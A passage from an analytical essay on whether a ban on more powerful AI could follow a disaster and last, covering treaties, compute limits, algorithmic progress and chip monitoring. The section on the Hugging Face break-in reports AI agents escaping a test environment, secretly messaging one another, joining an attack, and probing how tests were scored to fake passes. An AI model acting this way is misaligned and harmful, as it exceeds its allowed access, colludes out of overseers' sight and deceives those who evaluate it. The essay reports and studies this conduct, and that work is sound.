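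The argument is convincing that a disaster would cause anger, but less convincing that it would lead to a ban. Unlike a country that gives up reactors, a government that stopped AI research would have to worry about who else was continuing it. The post mostly predicts heavy regulation of companies, which would restrict AI without giving it up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks when some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should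 have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. The investigators concentrated on a single week, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). It met some of the conditions for a warning shot unusually well, because it was sudden, it made headlines around the world, and OpenAI said AI was responsible, so the cause wasn't in dispute. But it caused no deaths or lasting disruption that most people would have noticed.

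The backlash was weak too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Even Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, praised OpenAI's help and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The cause of the accident also looked fixable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Both accounts encourage people to blame poor supervision at one company, and better supervision is a much easier remedy than a ban.

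OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, then resumed, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in August. In this kind of training, a model improves through trial, error and reward. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

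Few people in politics or the industry asked for a ban. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by The National (2026), wanted compulsory safety tests, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Protesters marched on the headquarters of AI companies, but *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* explains that they asked each chief executive to promise to pause if everyone else did. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

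Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once told an interviewer that "we don't have an emergency" of the kind that makes companies give up profits, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed compulsory outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. That month California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit blames one company, which is what advocates of accident leveraging hoped to avoid.

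By early December no government had banned the development of more powerful AI. This counts against the idea that a clear, well-documented incident is enough to bring about a ban, but it is weak evidence about a disaster that kills thousands of people. Five months is also a short time. Italians did not vote against nuclear power until nineteen months after Chernobyl.

### Who would be left to decide

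Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to ban it permanently. Whether they would depends on what else survived, and nobody has direct evidence, though a permanent ban seems likely at first sight.

If an AI-assisted attack killed a few hundred thousand people but left governments, data centres and chip factories intact, the people deciding how to respond would mostly be the ministers, generals and heads of AI companies who were in charge before. The company that made the model could blame the person who misused it, its competitors could blame the company, and a government could blame a foreign enemy. Each of these explanations would let most of the industry continue, and blaming a foreign enemy would also give the government a reason to build more AI.

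A ban would have its best chance in that world if powerful people thought AI threatened their own position. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that leaders would stop AI development to protect an order that favours them. The shoguns who restricted guns and the officials who dismantled the Ming fleet had similar motives. Fear of another disaster could give such leaders public support, but they would need a reason of their own to keep the ban once the public lost interest.

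A much worse disaster might leave few chip factories working. Only a handful of plants make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines and materials from several continents, so a collapse of trade could stop production even at undamaged plants. Power would probably pass to whoever controlled food, fuel and weapons, such as armies, provincial governments or the countries that had suffered least. AI companies would have lost their influence along with most of their customers and money.

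These new rulers would give up little by banning AI at first, because they could make little of it anyway. The decision would be harder once somebody could build chip factories again. Until then, the temptation would be to use the chips that had survived. A government with a working data centre might use AI to plan harvests, find medicines or defeat its neighbours, and would have good reason to hide that use.

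Survivors would also find it harder to learn what had happened. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's records to understand one week of activity by its agents, and had to rely on AI to read most of them. After a collapse, the records might be gone, along with the people who could interpret them. Some survivors would blame AI, but others might blame the enemy they had been fighting, the government that had failed to protect them, or scientists in general.

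A taboo seems more likely in the damaged world, since nearly everyone would have lost someone and few people would earn a living from AI. But people might blame the wrong thing. Those who blamed computers of every kind could give up far more than they needed to, while those who blamed a foreign enemy might see no reason to give up AI at all.

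## How long a ban on AI could be kept

If governments agreed to ban the development of more powerful AI, whether after a disaster or in time to prevent one, they would have to keep the ban while many people still knew how AI works. Some would also stand to gain a great deal by breaking it, and doing so would take less and less equipment.

Most of the detailed planning for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), call for a halt that lasts as long as necessary, whether that means "years, decades, or centuries". MIRI expects that superintelligence would wipe out humanity if it were built with anything like present methods. Its staff therefore have good reason to look for weaknesses in a ban, but also some reason to present one as feasible.

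### The proposal for an international halt

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs.

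| Total computation in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |

The proposal is a moratorium that would end once the danger had passed. Its limit on training compute is low, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as much. But people could keep using existing AI systems, and developers of narrow products such as self-driving cars would get exemptions.

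To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. They would move any group larger than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous access to the monitored chips, although tamper-proof devices on the chips might later replace some inspectors. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, and perhaps sabotage or force if they tried to build superintelligence anyway.

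A smaller agreement would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They concede that no government is ready to sign the full agreement and suggest building up to it in stages.

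### Factories, data centres and hidden chips

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to impose a halt to AI. Hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. So few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could track nearly all new production. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors could look for others in satellite images, power records and sales documents, whereas Soviet biological weapons laboratories looked like civilian ones.

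Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control than new ones. Smugglers leave few records, and governments that see a ban coming might stockpile chips. Armies also keep some in secret data centres. A government that had declared every chip it owned would still have to convince its rivals that it had no others.

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are being used for. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI system can look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise. Developers may also learn to split a large training run among many small sites, each with too few chips to be monitored.

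If governments could not trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. This would be reliable, but everyone would lose the AI systems the treaty was supposed to let them keep. Barnett thinks governments might accept intrusive inspections if they were frightened enough. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

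### How quickly a limit becomes too high

A limit on computation gets weaker over time because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers train an equally able system with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

*C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ*

where *C₀* is the amount needed at the start. If *r* is 3, the computation falls about 59,000-fold in ten years. If research restrictions reduced *r* to 1.2, it would fall only about 240-fold in thirty.

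Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the ban begins, a thousand times the upper limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The computation needed would have to fall 4,000-fold before an unmonitored group of that size could train the system in a year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall in 10 years | Fall in 30 years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
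|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6-fold | 240-fold | 45 |
| 1.6-fold | 110-fold | 1.3 million-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 200 trillion-fold | 7½ |

The thirty-year figure for threefold progress is unrealistic, because methods cannot improve without limit. But the last column shows that the rate matters greatly even over shorter periods. With threefold progress, developers could train the dangerous system within the legal limit after a little over six years, unless governments had lowered the limit.

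Estimates of how fast the computation needed is now falling vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a sixtyfold yearly fall by one method, and at that rate the 16 chips would be enough in two years. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the computation needed falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

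Progress might slow under a ban even if research were not restricted. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the gain from new methods is only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computation in larger training runs. If the argument is right, a cap on computation would remove much of the benefit of new methods, and someone with 16 hidden chips would gain less from them than the average rates suggest.

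Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A similar discovery during a ban could make the limits obsolete before governments had time to change them.

Chips are improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. The cap on unmonitored chips is set in H100-equivalents, so better chips would not raise the amount of computing power it allows, but they would make an illegal cluster cheaper to buy and easier to hide.

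### Policing research

The proposal restricts research because AI could keep improving through better methods even if computation were limited. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think this case is an exception. Without the restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

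The coalition would forbid work that made general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

A ban would be easier to keep because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI. If a government recruited several of the best for a secret project, their colleagues might notice. But these researchers far outnumber the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, and a ban would require many of them to give up their careers.

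Research is still much harder to police than chips. Researchers can develop an idea with a small computer, or move to a country that refuses inspections. A government may be unwilling to open its classified programmes to inspectors even if they contain no AI research. The results of illegal work would not stay secret for long. Hatz cites a study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The study concluded that key ideas would leak from AI projects even under security as tight as the bomb laboratory's.

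AI systems that can do AI research would make these measures much weaker. Inspectors can interview a few thousand people, but they would learn little that way about a hidden model working on better algorithms. Barnett notes that AI companies are already racing to automate AI research.

Illegal research could be slow for several reasons. Barnett and Scher suggest that new ideas may become harder to find, and that people hiding from inspectors would have few chips to test them on. If companies had kept their best methods secret for years before the ban, outsiders would also have to rediscover those methods. If the ban in the table began with present methods and nobody could hide chips, it would last 7½ years if methods improved threefold a year and 45 years if they improved 1.2-fold a year. How well governments controlled research could therefore matter more than the exact limit they set.

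### Models that nobody can delete

Governments could correct some failures of a ban after they happened. Barnett sorts the main ones by how easily they could be undone.

| Can governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Cheating on chip monitoring; political pressure from AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |
| With difficulty | Losing track of chips; training spread over many sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
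| Hardly ever | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

Trained models are in the last group because they are easy to copy. Each of the largest openly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that all of them are gone.

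Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. A ban caused by a disaster would probably come too late for that. The model responsible might still exist, and anyone with a copy could use it without doing any forbidden training or research. Governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which is much harder than watching large data centres.

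### One defector among ten

Nuclear accidents become more likely as countries build more reactors, so a ban that most countries keep still removes most of the danger. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could threaten the whole world. In that case, a ban might fail completely even if nine out of ten countries kept it.

If each of *n* states has a chance *p* of breaking the ban in any year, and the states act independently, the chance that all of them keep it for *T* years is

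*P = (1 − p)ⁿᵀ*

If *p* is 0.2 per cent, one state has an 82 per cent chance of keeping the ban for a century, but the chance that ten states all do so is only 13.5 per cent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a state would break a ban on AI.

| Assumption | Chance that the ban survives 100 years |
|---|---|
| One state, 0.2% risk a year | 82% |
| Ten independent states, 0.2% each | 13.5% |
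| Ten states, with inspections that halve each one's risk | 37% |
| Ten states, with nine in ten attempts caught and stopped in time | 82% |
| Ten states, with half of each one's risk coming from crises that hit all of them | 33% |
| Ten states, with all of the risk coming from shared crises | 82% |

Inspections can discourage a government from cheating, which lowers *p*, and can expose a violation early enough for other states to stop it. If they stopped nine attempts in ten, a ban that depended on ten states would be as reliable as one that depended on a single state whose attempts were never stopped. This requires violations to be slow and visible, such as building a large data centre, and gets harder as the equipment needed shrinks.

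Shared crises change the result because states don't act independently. The five countries that left the landmine treaty all gave notice within a two-month period, for the same reason. If the total risk of each state breaking the ban stays the same, there will be more years without a violation when violations happen together. But a crisis that led states to break the ban might leave none willing to enforce it.

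A crisis could also add to each state's existing risk of breaking the ban, which would make the ban shorter. The calculation leaves out growing temptation too. A state might have a 0.2 per cent chance of breaking the ban while doing so takes 100,000 chips, and a much higher chance once it takes only 100.

### What governments would give up

A ban on stronger AI would be less painful than a ban on all AI, because people would keep the systems they relied on, and few would miss a medicine that a better system might have discovered.

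However, AI companies would know exactly what they were losing. AI Impacts expects particular companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Investors have paid for new data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of their own persuasive AI systems, and thinks they might win public support by promising cures and less dangerous work.

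Rivalry between governments could end a ban even if nobody had cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad would have to weigh the danger of letting a rival build superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the ban and trying to build it first. A false rumour could be enough to end the ban if inspectors could not disprove it. A war between the United States and China would be a greater threat to the ban, since it would stop most cooperation and give both sides a reason to want stronger AI.

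Some researchers would rely on threats instead of trust. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which each power deters the others from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack their AI facilities. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because it works only if rivals can detect and damage a project. Rivals probably can while training needs many thousands of chips, but not if it fits in a small building.

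A new government could also withdraw its country from a ban. Barnett and Scher say that a long moratorium would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a change of president. Elections have been at least as great a threat to phase-outs of nuclear power.

### No agreed way to end it

A moratorium needs a test for when it should end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including alignment research that has solved problems reliably for years, expert agreement on methods for controlling superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They leave the details open, so companies that wanted to resume could claim to have met the conditions, and opponents could always ask for another year of evidence.

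Finke compared several tests for when to end a ban and found problems with each. If the ban had a fixed end date, companies could spend the time preparing to restart. If it ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the ban could stage an accident, and a quiet period under the ban would not show that stronger systems were safe. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide, but might reject its answer. Evidence that researchers and societies had prepared for the risks would be the most accurate test, but governments would find it harder to agree on the result.

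Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments still could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose the notice period partly because the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre so far is about four months, and members would want time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

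Such terms might persuade more governments to join, but five years is much shorter than the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary. Like most laws, an indefinite ban would stay in force until its opponents managed to repeal it. If the ban expired, its supporters would have to win the argument again every few years, probably while fear was fading.

### Uninventing the bomb

The discussion so far assumes that people would always know how to build AI. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged a similar assumption about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that making a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, much of which would disappear if weapons designers retired without training successors. A later generation would still have the physics textbooks and even the drawings, but it would have to reinvent the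 bomb instead of copying it. In *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter written with Spinardi, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough for this to happen.

The evidence comes from the history of bomb programmes and from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had not foreseen, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to shape plutonium.

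Having the plans did not let other countries build an atomic bomb quickly. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists, some of the best in Europe, then took four years to copy it. This was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the same writers' newspaper summary of their argument. The war had wrecked Soviet industry and plutonium was hard to produce, so missing skills explain only part of the delay.

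Later designers still relied on judgement and tests, even with powerful computers. They considered a prediction good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some staff started to trust their calculations too much. When tests resumed, one showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

MacKenzie gives three reasons why losing the skill to build a bomb might not by itself prevent a new one. Later builders would know that a bomb was possible, which had been uncertain before 1945. They could learn related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. They might also manage with a much cruder weapon than the existing programmes had built. Uninventing the bomb would therefore still require controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, and governments would have to no longer want the bomb. Lost skill would mainly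 slow a new programme, giving others more time to detect it.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops the idea into a plan for making disarmament hard to reverse. The plan would let the skills decay and also dismantle the whole system around the weapons, including the institutions that maintain them and the belief that they are valuable. Ming officials took apart the system behind the treasure fleets in much the same way.

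### Could people forget how to build AI?

AI software would be much harder to forget than bombs. Someone with a drawing of a bomb would still have most of the work to do, whereas someone with a copy of a trained model and a suitable computer could run it without understanding how it was trained. Published papers and code also record far more of the method than the early bomb programmes released. Some practical skill would still disappear, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and people would have to recover it by trial and error.

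A surviving model could even help to replace lost experts by answering questions and writing code. But it could draw only on its training data, which would lack most of the skills that nobody wrote down.

Chip-making is much closer to MacKenzie and Spinardi's case. Barnett calls it one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and notes that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Engineers learn a great deal about running a factory by practice, and they rely on suppliers with their own skills. If the factories closed for forty years, whoever reopened them would have the manuals but few people who had ever made an advanced chip.

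Governments could strengthen a ban by destroying existing AI chips and dismantling the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to pursue superintelligence. Inspectors would have years to notice the rebuilding. Scher and colleagues don't recommend this approach, because people would lose the useful AI systems they already had.

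The same exceptions apply to chips as to bombs. Everyone would know that advanced chips were possible. If the ban spared other electronics, factories that made chips for phones and cars would preserve many of the skills an AI industry needs. Better algorithms could also make cruder chips good enough for AI.

### Unable or unwilling

After a disaster severe enough to destroy the chip industry, survivors might build no powerful AI for decades because they couldn't. Later historians could easily mistake this for a taboo, which restrains people from doing something they are able to do. The two would look alike for as long as nobody had the chips.

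The inability to build AI could last longer than any treaty against it. The estimate of a decade assumes a deliberate shutdown that leaves trade, electricity and universities intact. After a collapse, people would have to restore those first, so recovery could plausibly take several decades, although nobody has a reliable estimate. Surviving chips would fail one by one in the meantime, but a few might run old models for years.

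If industry took forty or fifty years to recover enough to build AI again, most people who remembered the disaster as adults would be dead or very old by then. Until that point, people would have given up almost nothing by keeping the ban, because they couldn't have built AI anyway, so nobody would know how strong the ban was. It would first be tested by a new generation that knew of the disaster only from records and could see what AI had once done for people.

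Recovery would also be uneven. The first country to make advanced chips again might face no equal rival, and perhaps no working inspection system to stop it. The ban could continue if that country had kept a strong taboo against AI, but otherwise it might start building AI at once.

Governments in a damaged world could still use the delay to prepare. They could put the ban into law while they had little to lose by it, teach children why it existed, and require inspections before anyone reopened a chip factory. A law can last a long time when people have forgotten it, but people would notice this one again as soon as the factories reopened.

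### Would competition break a ban?

People who think a ban could hold argue that stopping progress in one industry is fairly normal. Most innovation in a field happens in a few cities, where skilled people, investors and customers are close together. When regulation ruins such a centre, the work usually doesn't move to a country with looser rules, because few countries have everything it needs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines sooner than Western countries, but the best medical research stayed in the West. Money and talented people leave the regulated industry for others, which slows its progress further.

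They also think it is easier to prevent an invention than its spread. The first people to build something don't know whether the problems they face can be solved, while those who copy it know that it works, can study the design and can see what it is worth. If no one has yet built superintelligence, a government tempted to break the ban would have to spend heavily on something that might fail. By this argument, the spread of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how well a ban on a new kind of AI would work.

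Norms could help keep the ban in place. AI Impacts found that companies rarely defy safety rules on reactors or medical trials, partly because doing so would ruin their reputations. Regulators also tend to be cautious, since the public blames them for approvals that go wrong but gives them little credit for those that go well. AI officials with similar incentives would be slow to lift the ban.

The case against a lasting ban is that AI offers more to whoever breaks the rule than other technologies have. A country that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain power over its neighbours, which it would not gain by running unapproved medical trials. AI researchers can also work from almost anywhere. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo among scientists would work as well as it did for geoengineering, because that field was small and new, whereas many people have already built careers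 in AI.

Critics also fear that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but they think superintelligence would be the greater threat to freedom because it could give a few people control over everyone else. The ban would have to become more intrusive as the computation needed to build dangerous AI fell, and more people would then oppose it.

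Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different times. Before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous system, a ban has to prevent an invention, and the need for large chip factories and data centres makes that practical for at least several years. Controls on research might extend this period to decades. After a disaster caused by such a system, everyone would know that it could be built, and somebody might still have a copy. Governments would then have to prevent its spread, which they have found much harder with other technologies. Preventing it would be easier if the disaster had also destroyed the chip industry.
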